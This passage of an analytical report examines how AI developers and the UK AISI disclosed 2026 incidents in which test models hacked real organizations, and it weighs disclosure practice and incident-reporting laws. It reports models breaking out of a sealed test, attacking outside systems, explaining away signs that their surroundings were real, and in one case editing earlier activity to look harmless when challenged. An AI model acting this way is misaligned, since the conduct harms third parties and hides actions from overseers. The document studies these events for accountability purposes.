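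Anthropic's first revision came five days after this report. OpenAI had called its incident a "warning shot", and in September Anthropic used the same expression for the summer's incidents. People who work on AI safety have used it for years, though, so either company could have chosen it independently. OpenAI's admission may have made it easier for Anthropic to admit to alignment problems, but Anthropic had better reasons of its own, including the experiments on Mythos 5 and AISI's report. In that report, the same model acted against real people through internet access that the testers had allowed on purpose, so a misconfigured connection could not explain the case.

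Anthropic's choice of which cases to discuss together also affected how bad they looked. In September, it wrote that Claude had never tried to hide evidence of its actions or coordinate with other agents, but this referred only to the four incidents in Irregular's environments. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 had edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged its code. Anthropic told readers it was leaving AISI's case for later, and covered it on October 23 in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Still, someone who read only the September report would have had a better impression of Mythos 5 than the full record supports.

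The summer's incidents have since become a standard for judging newer ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, or got around a restriction on data. Some involved US government websites. The company called these cases "significantly less severe" than the hacking incidents. That is probably true, but a company can usually say something similar if it compares each new incident with its worst one.

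### What a company can know after a week

Anthropic attributed its overconfident claims in July to its wish to disclose quickly. Disclosing quickly does limit what a company can know. Network records can show within days which model acted, how it reached the internet and whose systems it entered, but Anthropic took another six weeks to work out why the model acted.

But publishing quickly didn't require Anthropic to take a position on what its models believed. AISI had about as much time, and it described the evidence as "a mixed picture" and wrote that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. This was easier for AISI, which hadn't trained the model and had no product to defend. Anthropic also had to distinguish its own incident from a rival's, and the claim that Claude had been misled was an important part of the distinction. The comparison may therefore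 have encouraged Anthropic to make a stronger claim than the evidence justified.

A company that adopts another's explanation in the first few days may also repeat its mistakes. On August 5, Meta compared its case with earlier ones. Anthropic didn't finish correcting its account until more than a month later, and those corrections didn't automatically change Meta's statement.

The description "similar" also gives readers very little information about what Meta's model did or why, because even one company's models can behave very differently behind the same kind of open connection. Anthropic found that its three models had gone wrong in different ways, although all three worked in environments built by Irregular. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. Mythos 5 explained away the evidence that its surroundings were real. The research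 model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica.

A company can publish quickly and avoid most of this problem by reporting the facts it has confirmed without drawing conclusions about the model's motives. It can also describe its incident in enough detail that readers don't need a rival's report to understand it.

### Publicity, blame and alarm

Some security specialists thought the companies were using their incidents to advertise. In Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's July post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He joked that anyone else who had committed a serious computer crime would have had lawyers, not the marketing team, write the statement. The post gives some support to this view. Its headline presented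 OpenAI as Hugging Face's partner in addressing the incident, and its text included a chart of recent models' performance in simulated cyberattacks.

OpenAI could reply that defenders needed to know quickly what the models could do. It could also point to its August report, in which it admitted that a team had noticed unauthorized internet access in late May. That admission doesn't help sell its models, but it wasn't entirely voluntary, because by August politicians and rival executives were pressing for a full explanation.

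Jake Moore of the security company ESET suggested that OpenAI's "marketing success" had made Anthropic happier to admit to the same problem. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Esteban Kolsky said that Anthropic seemed to be measuring its talent against OpenAI's. But Anthropic wrote that Claude had used basic techniques and had found no complex vulnerabilities, whereas we would expect a company copying a boast to emphasize its models' skill.

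Constellation Research made a better point when it read the claim that the newest model had stopped by itself as a hint to buy the latest version. Good behavior can be as useful in advertising as hacking ability. But Anthropic later weakened the claim by publishing the re-runs in which the model kept attacking, which a company interested only in sales would have had little reason to do.

Meta attracted less of this criticism, although WUWM (2026) pointed out that Meta's statement came on the day Mark Zuckerberg announced a preview of a new coding product. The timing is weak evidence of a publicity plan, because Meta was confirming a news story and hadn't chosen when it came out.

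Johannes Klingebiel of Media Lab Bayern, also speaking to Straight Arrow News, objected to the idea that a model had gone "rogue", because it lets a company blame the model for a badly run experiment. OpenAI didn't use that word in its July post, but it made the models the main actors, describing how they found flaws, stole credentials and moved through networks, while its own staff appear mostly as the people who responded. According to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), others argued that testers shouldn't be surprised when a model hacks real systems to reach a goal that could well involve hacking them. AISI had released some of its prompts, so readers could judge how far its instructions invited the behavior.

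Klingebiel's objection is weaker against Anthropic, which first blamed the test setup and only later the models. The later explanation reflected worse on the company, because Anthropic decides how its models are trained and could connect their behavior to a choice it had made. Describing a model as misaligned therefore excuses its developer only if the developer doesn't explain how the model came to be that way.

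In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, accused the labs of "fear-mongering" about something practitioners had seen for years. In 2019, an early Horizon3 agent running on a co-founder's home network looked up the default password for a sound card's control page and logged in. A misconfigured firewall then let it out, and it began scanning other systems.

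That agent's escape resembles the Claude incidents, which also involved an open route and simple methods. It is much less like the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents shared discoveries and combined several unknown flaws. OpenAI can therefore defend calling the scale and sophistication of its case "unprecedented", but not the fact that an agent left its test. Antani's example also makes the labs look less careful, because specialists had known about the danger since 2019 and the labs could have prepared for it.

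Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor took the opposite view in Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*. Stamos was glad the incidents had happened because they served as a warning, and expected criminals and governments to have similar tools within months as models with removable safeguards improved. Antani and Stamos both work for companies that sell security, so commercial interest doesn't explain why Antani found the labs' accounts alarmist while Stamos found the incidents useful.

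### Models described as too dangerous to release

A company can also warn of a danger before anything has gone wrong, by saying that a model is too risky to release. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a system that wrote fluent text. It withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

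In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws, and gave access to selected organizations instead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed this as "fear-based marketing". Four months later, OpenAI said it was slowing the release of Astra. Axios reported that OpenAI had found "critical" hacking abilities in internal tests and couldn't yet keep them under control.

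OpenAI might have copied an announcement that had brought Anthropic a lot of attention. Altman's remark doesn't rule this out, because a company can criticize a rival's marketing and still learn from it. But OpenAI had at least three reasons to slow Astra that didn't depend on Anthropic's example. Its models had just broken into Hugging Face. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework had defined a Critical level for cybersecurity a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. And outside tests suggested that several companies' models were reaching similar levels of ability.

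AISI had run some of those tests on GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model older than Astra. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. AISI had already seen a jump in ability with Mythos Preview, and concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. This is good evidence for a common cause. It also weakens Altman's charge, because a warning can help a company's marketing and still be accurate.

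OpenAI had used this framing for GPT-2 seven years earlier, so it may not have learned it from Anthropic. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked at OpenAI then and co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. Anthropic's founders may have brought the practice with them, in which case shared staff would partly explain the similarity.

The warnings also concerned somewhat different dangers. OpenAI worried about what people would do with GPT-2, and Anthropic had a similar concern about Mythos Preview. In a risk report, Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but noted that it sometimes took worrying steps to get around obstacles. By the time OpenAI slowed Astra, it also had to consider what its models might do without anyone directing them. If OpenAI had copied Anthropic's announcement, it would probably have described a danger closer to the one Anthropic described.

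Dated internal records would best separate the two explanations, because they could show whether OpenAI's staff proposed the delay after seeing Astra's test results or while planning how to present the model. Without those records, researchers could compare models that scored about the same on AISI's tests. If a company released one with no special warning and described another as exceptionally dangerous, something other than hacking ability would have to explain the difference.

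The length of a delay is harder to interpret. OpenAI published Astra's system card on September 3, less than a month after news coverage of the incidents had peaked. A company could choose a short delay to gain attention without losing many sales, or because it needed a few weeks to finish its safeguards. Records of what changed in those weeks would help distinguish these explanations. They might also show that Astra's abilities caused the delay, while the attention given to Mythos Preview influenced how OpenAI announced it.

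## Whether similar disclosures help or mislead the public

Internal records might settle whether OpenAI copied Anthropic's way of announcing a dangerous model, but the public will probably never see them. Most people have just the published accounts, and the similarities matter to them only if they make real risks easier or harder to understand. Whether a company copied has little effect on this. Readers benefit when a company copies a rival's habit of giving exact dates, but not when it independently writes the same vague warning as everyone else.

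### What readers gain from similar reports

The most obvious benefit is that if every company gave the same basic facts about its incidents, readers could see which companies had the worst records and whether those records were improving. Companies sometimes respond to this kind of exposure. *Whose Risks Count?* reports that US mines had fewer injuries once their operators had to report safety records to investors, and that AI developers reduced differences in their systems' error rates after an outside audit exposed those differences.

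In both examples, people could compare companies because the reports differed in content, even if they shared a format. Injuries and error rates are also fairly easy to count. A mine operator can hardly overlook an injured miner, but Anthropic overlooked an intrusion for about seven months. If two AI companies report their incidents under identical headings, the one reporting more may simply have searched its records more thoroughly.

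A disclosure can also prompt other companies to search, as OpenAI's did in July. Anthropic's staff could act on it because OpenAI had described its own case. If OpenAI had only published a standard paragraph about taking security seriously, they would not have known what to look for. Prompted searches can be too narrow, though. Anthropic's later search of 481 million transcripts began by selecting those with signs of internet access, so it was best suited to finding more incidents of a kind that companies had already reported.

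The remaining argument for convergence is that expecting all companies to disclose incidents protects the honest ones. After Anthropic disclosed that attackers had misused Claude, the Indian think tank Takshashila argued in *AI Safety is a Market Failure* that markets have punished companies for such disclosures but not their silent competitors. If everyone expected every developer to report its incidents, a developer that did so would stand out less.

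Research on data breaches supports parts of this argument. Haapamäki and Sihvonen's *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* describes a review of 45 studies in which Spanos and Angelis found that a reported breach significantly hurt the company's share price in about three-quarters of cases. It also describes a study by Chen and colleagues of companies' annual reports after a breach. Investors marked down companies that failed to expand their cybersecurity warnings, but reacted neutrally to those that expanded them as expected. So when investors expect a disclosure, omitting it can hurt a company's share price more than making it.

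However, a company can meet that kind of expectation by writing more, even if it reveals nothing. Meta met the expectation of a public admission in August with a very short statement. If companies face fewer consequences for admitting incidents, they may also face fewer consequences for the incidents themselves, which would weaken their reason to prevent them. India's AI governance guidelines, which Takshashila quotes, call for a database that encourages reports "without the threat of penalties". Such a database could reveal more incidents, but somebody would still need to hold companies responsible for the harm they cause.

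### When everyone publishes the same warning

Critics of convergence worry most about boilerplate, general wording that would fit any company and so reveals little about the one using it. Companies' cybersecurity warnings are a good test of this worry because regulators have encouraged or required them since 2011 and researchers can check them against later breaches.

In October 2011, the SEC published guidance on how companies should disclose cybersecurity risks. Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, found that before the guidance, companies that warned about cybersecurity in their annual reports were more likely to report an incident afterwards, so investors could learn something from the warning. After the guidance, the association was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggested that the SEC may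 have unintentionally encouraged companies to publish warnings whatever their level of risk.

Similar disclosures can mislead the public without anyone lying. In an invented example, 20 of 100 companies have weak security and a 30% chance of a breach, and the other 80 have good security and a 5% chance. At first only ten companies publish a warning, eight of them with weak security. Then a regulator asks for warnings, and 90 companies publish one regardless of their security.

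| | Breach rate among companies that warn | Breach rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Before: 8 weak and 2 good companies warn | 25% | 8% |
| After: 18 weak and 72 good companies warn | 10% | 10% |

Before the change, a company with a warning was three times as likely to have a breach as a company without one. After the change, readers learn nothing from a warning, even though every warning is true and no company's security has changed.

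The warnings may still have been useful despite the weaker association. Li and colleagues concluded that their findings generally supported the SEC's emphasis on cybersecurity, and they also found that the length of a warning was related to later incidents. A reader might therefore have learned more from how much a company wrote than from whether it wrote anything.

In 2023, the SEC went further and required companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks. In a study published in April 2026, Haapamäki and Sihvonen examined 3,440 of the first descriptions, from 2024. The rule led the typical company to add 29 sentences, mostly about its procedures and the roles of its directors and managers. The typical company also kept its older cybersecurity warnings, which grew from 25 sentences to 26 in a year.

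Much of the new text was padding. The researchers had a language model summarize each description, and the summaries were 59% shorter on average, although an earlier study had found a 79% reduction for the sections in which managers discuss their companies' results. The descriptions contained about five concrete details per hundred words, such as names, dates or figures.

Companies that had suffered a cyberattack did not write longer or more specific descriptions than other companies. This is partly because the rule requires every company to describe its procedures, so a company that has been breached has little to add. Companies did write longer and more specific descriptions when their close competitors had done so. Haapamäki and Sihvonen interpret this as mimicry, but the reflection problem applies here too, because competitors also face similar threats and may use the same lawyers.

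Investors showed little interest in how the descriptions differed. The researchers looked at 1,204 filings that did not coincide with an earnings announcement. They found that neither the share price nor trading volume in the surrounding three days was related to how long, padded or specific the description was. Investors may have found the descriptions empty, or they may already have known what mattered from other reports.

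Companies write more specifically when they have to report a particular event. Haapamäki and Sihvonen quote two of AT&T's filings from 2024. In February, AT&T warned that cyberattacks "could have a material adverse effect on our operations", which any telephone company could have written. In July, it reported that it had learned on April 19 of a claim that someone had copied its call logs, and that it believed attackers had, between April 14 and 25, taken records of customers' calls and texts.

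Standard wording may not mean that a company is hiding something. Larger companies and those facing greater cyber risk wrote more padding, but the larger ones also gave more specific details, so a reader who dismissed every padded report would miss some of the most informative ones. A careful company also has good reason to be vague, because details can help attackers. But companies have a less respectable reason to use standard wording too. Cazier and colleagues, cited by Haapamäki and Sihvonen, found that courts and regulators were less likely to judge long, standardized disclosures inadequate. A lawyer who knew this would advise an AI company to warn about everything in familiar language.

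### When several reports count as one

Readers may also treat several similar reports as independent confirmation of a risk. Suppose someone believes there is a 10% chance that a particular risk is real. A company's report of the risk is four times likelier if the risk is real than if it isn't. The starting odds are 1 to 9, and each independent report multiplies them by four. After three reports, the odds are:

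(1/9) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9

That is a probability of 64/73, or about 88%. Suppose instead that the second and third companies repeated the first company's conclusion without any evidence of their own. The reader should then multiply the odds by four only once, which gives odds of 4/9 and a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

| Number of reports | All independent | One report and copies of it |
|---|---|---|
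| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 64% | 31% |
| 3 | 88% | 31% |

Readers usually don't know whether later reports are copies. Suppose a company that looks at the evidence itself reports the risk 80% of the time if it is real and 20% of the time if it isn't, which gives the ratio of four. Suppose also that a reader initially thinks it equally likely that the second and third companies will copy the first or that all three will judge independently. After three matching reports, the reader should raise the estimated chance of copying from 50% to about 82%, because copies always agree and independent reports often don't. The reader should therefore put the chance that the risk is real at about 41%, well below 59%, the midpoint between 88% (if the reports are independent) and 31% (if the later ones are copies).

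The summer 2026 reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and Meta weren't copies of one another. Each described real events involving different models or different targets. But real events can still share a cause, and whether they confirm one another depends on the claim a reader is using them to support.

| Claim | OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | The incidents in Irregular's tests | The incident in AISI's test |
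|---|---|---|---|
| Models will attack real systems if they can reach them | Supports it | Support it, with models from three developers | Supports it |
| Models can break out of a sealed test | Supports it | No support | No support |
| Contractors may leave test environments open by mistake | No support | Support it, but mostly through one contractor's fault | No support, because AISI allowed access on purpose |

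The first claim has the most independent support, because the models in Irregular's tests came from three developers and AISI's case shows the same behavior in a different environment. The second claim has much less support, since only OpenAI's models broke out. Someone who hears that four organizations reported models "escaping" would greatly overestimate the evidence for the second claim.

### How separate events merged in public

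News coverage encouraged this mistake. In a correction to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, Axios explained that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The editors added that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape".

Some other outlets also used "escaped" in their headlines, including ABC News in *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies*, introduced the story by saying that Claude models "broke free of sandbox", meaning a sealed test environment. The word was avoidable, and the headline of an Associated Press story on ABC11, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), left it out. Horne (2026), in *Anthropic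 found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, reported that Anthropic described a failure of containment, whereas in OpenAI's case the models had exploited an unknown flaw.

ABC News' *'A concern to all': Should you worry about autonomous AI hacks?* (2026), an August 11 article by the reporter who covered the story in July, explains clearly that only OpenAI's model had slipped out of a closed test, and that in the other cases somebody had given the model internet access, deliberately or by accident. But the article also includes OpenAI's pause in testing its Astra model in the same series of disclosures. That pause was a response to findings from internal assessments of the model's abilities, not to another attack.

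Experts quoted in that article drew different conclusions from the same events. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, thought the incidents were a cause for concern, "but not in a science fiction-y way", because people had built insecure test environments and told the models what to do. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was more worried that the models were so capable when nobody knew how to make them safe. To weigh these views, a reader would need to know how each model had reached the internet and what its instructions were.

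Databases can preserve a mistake for longer than the news does. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry titled *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*. Its summary, labelled as AI-generated, describes models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as escaping controlled environments and attacking outside platforms, "notably Hugging Face". A reader could easily conclude that all three companies' models had attacked Hugging Face, when only OpenAI's had. A second AI-generated passage on the page, which explains why the event counts as an incident, mentions only OpenAI's models. The OECD warns that the information isn't its official view.

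Researchers use this monitor as a data source. *Whose Risks Count?* took 6,129 of its 9,001 incidents from the monitor, after screening the reports and grouping those that described the same event. Those steps should catch some errors, but a researcher who only counted entries could count several incidents as one or blame the wrong company.

The companies' disclosures caused only part of this confusion. Anthropic had listed the differences between its case and OpenAI's, but some journalists merged the two anyway. Meta and Irregular contributed more to the confusion by describing their cases mainly as similar to earlier ones. The disclosures also came so close together that reporters had good reason to cover them as one story. More varied wording would probably not have helped much, but it might have helped if every disclosure had prominently stated how the model reached the internet.

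### Whether people stop listening

Critics also fear that the public will ignore a serious warning after hearing many similar ones. Many had appeared by late September. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Anthropic had recently reported only four incidents from its own search. Both figures can be correct if most of the tens of thousands were minor or of a different kind, but someone who saw only the headlines couldn't tell whether they were.

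Focus groups from that summer suggest that most people were far from tired of the subject. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of message testing with conservative and liberal men and women in the United States. The first, on July 28 and 29, included warnings about catastrophic risk from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

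In the second round, on August 13 and 20, the researchers replaced those warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack, which proved much more persuasive. Most participants had never heard of it, although OpenAI had disclosed its role more than three weeks earlier and Anthropic, AISI and Meta had since reported cases of their own. People can't grow tired of disclosures they haven't heard about. Repetition is more likely to affect reporters, politicians and security staff, who read all the reports.

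The focus groups can't show how much of the difference came from the Hugging Face story, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, and it acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. Engagious was looking for messages that would win support for regulation. Still, the result suggests that a concrete event can persuade people who have dismissed general warnings, which gives companies a reason to publish specific accounts.

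Polls show mixed public opinion after the summer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, updated on September 18, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves.

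Quinnipiac also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March poll. The summer's disclosures don't seem to have changed people's overall view of AI very much. This could mean that the alarms no longer affected people, that many people had missed them, or that a hacking incident at a software company has little bearing on what people expect from AI in daily life. The poll doesn't show which explanation is right.

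In the same poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If people distrust all the companies, three similar statements may convince them no more than one would, and might even make them suspect that the companies had agreed on a story.

None of these studies tested whether similar wording changes how people judge a risk. Neither did *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 960 people in the United States about the ways generative AI can fail and who should deal with the risks. Researchers could, however, use its questionnaire in an experiment that does. They could give one group a single incident report, a second group three reports of the same event in nearly identical words, and a third group three reports in different words. They could also tell half of the second and third groups that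 two of the reports were based on the first. If the extra reports raised readers' concern by the same amount whether or not they knew about the copying, readers would be mistaking repetition for confirmation.

### What the reporting laws make alike

Reporting laws could make AI companies' incident reports usefully similar, but they also risk leaving the same harms out of every report. Companies' securities filings already cover the relevant type of risk in only 2% of cases involving harm to society. A reporting law with an equally narrow list of harms would make such omissions harder to notice, because every company could truthfully say it had complied.

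*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks as of June 2026. All nine require or recommend a published safety framework, risk assessments and measures to reduce the risks. They differ more on which harms count and how quickly companies must report an incident.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU rules |
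|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Already apply to general-purpose models |
| Time to report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Main harms | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes with little human control | Much the same | These, plus harms to society such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights |
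| Who receives the report | State authorities | State authorities | The EU's AI Office, or national authorities for high-risk systems |
| Must anyone publish the individual report? | No | No | No |

The laws therefore make confidential reports more alike without giving the public much to compare. Starting in 2027, California will publish an annual summary of incidents, with the information combined and made anonymous. Readers could use it to see how common grave incidents are across the industry, but not to tell which developers had them, which is the comparison that seems to have mattered for US mines.

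A company that operates in all three places may write one report to meet the shortest deadline and adapt it for the others. Three days is probably too short to explain a model's behavior, since Anthropic took more than six weeks to do so. A short deadline is useful if authorities treat the report as a first notice. If companies never have to update it, regulators in several places could end up with the same premature explanation.

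CSIS found that current US bills define catastrophic risk by more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A reporting duty with such a threshold would exclude most or all of the incidents from the summer of 2026, even though developers and regulators learned a great deal from them. The EU's definition is broader and includes damage to infrastructure, people's rights and the environment.

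Some of these shared limits came from the companies. CSIS found that heavier proposed regulations failed in US states, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. Anthropic had also published a proposed framework explicitly to influence legislators. If lawmakers base a law on early company policies that omit a harm, companies can later omit the same harm because the law doesn't mention it.

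But a shared list can also add a category that companies would rather avoid, as the EU Code did with harmful manipulation. The objection to shared categories therefore applies only when the list is narrow. Lawmakers can make a narrow list less harmful by letting people report events that fit none of its categories, and by revising the list when such reports accumulate.

### Standard facts with free interpretation

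One proposal is to standardize the facts that companies give about an incident and leave companies free to interpret them. A public form could require the items in the left column below, and companies, reporters and critics could argue about the questions in the right column.

| Facts that every report would include | Questions left open to interpretation |
|---|---|
| The model and the safeguards in use | Are the company's released products safer? |
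| How the model reached outside systems | Did it "escape"? |
| What it did, and to whom | How serious was it? |
| Who noticed, and the dates | Did the company respond quickly enough? |
| Which records the company searched, and how | Are there likely to be more incidents? |
| What the company doesn't yet know | Why did the model behave that way? |

This would address several of these problems. Reporters could have seen at once that OpenAI's models had exploited a flaw to reach the internet and that Anthropic's had used an open connection. Anthropic's first report would have had an entry for almost every fact. Meta's public statement didn't say when the company had learned of the incident, so its report would have had obvious blanks that a comparison with other companies' cases would not have filled.

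Experience with cybersecurity reports gives the proposal some support. When the SEC asked companies to describe general procedures, they wrote long accounts that investors mostly ignored. But AT&T's report on a specific event included dates and the type of records taken. Standard questions seem to work better when each company has to give a different answer.

Fact and interpretation are harder to separate than the table suggests, because the choice of questions affects what readers notice. For example, a form that asked about network settings but not about training would have made Anthropic's incidents look like a contractor's mistake. Anthropic discovered only later that its choice between two versions of Mythos 5 had probably contributed to one of the incidents. If a form had required a single cause in the first week, the company would probably have chosen misconfiguration, and databases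 would have recorded that answer.

The form should therefore let companies answer "unknown" and require them to update their answers. Each update should show the old text beside the new, because companies have often described changes to their safety policies vaguely or not at all. Databases could then link to the current version and keep the earlier ones, which would also help researchers study copying.

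Publishing every fact would sometimes be dangerous. A full description of an unfixed software flaw could help criminals use it, and naming a victim could harm it further. Companies could give those details to a regulator, note in the public form that something is missing, and publish the details later. The regulator would need enough staff to check whether each omission was justified.

Someone would also need to check the facts that companies do publish. According to CSIS, California and New York considered requiring outside evaluators for the largest developers' models but dropped the requirement from their final laws. Illinois kept it. Without outside checks, a standard form could make an inaccurate report look more trustworthy than it is, because readers tend to assume that somebody has verified an official document.

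The hardest problem is the company that never looks for incidents. It would have none to report, and could seem safer than a rival that had searched millions of transcripts and reported everything it found. Regulators could reduce this advantage by requiring every large developer to file an annual form, even if it found nothing. Each developer would report how many test runs it did that year, how many of them it searched, and what the search was designed to detect.
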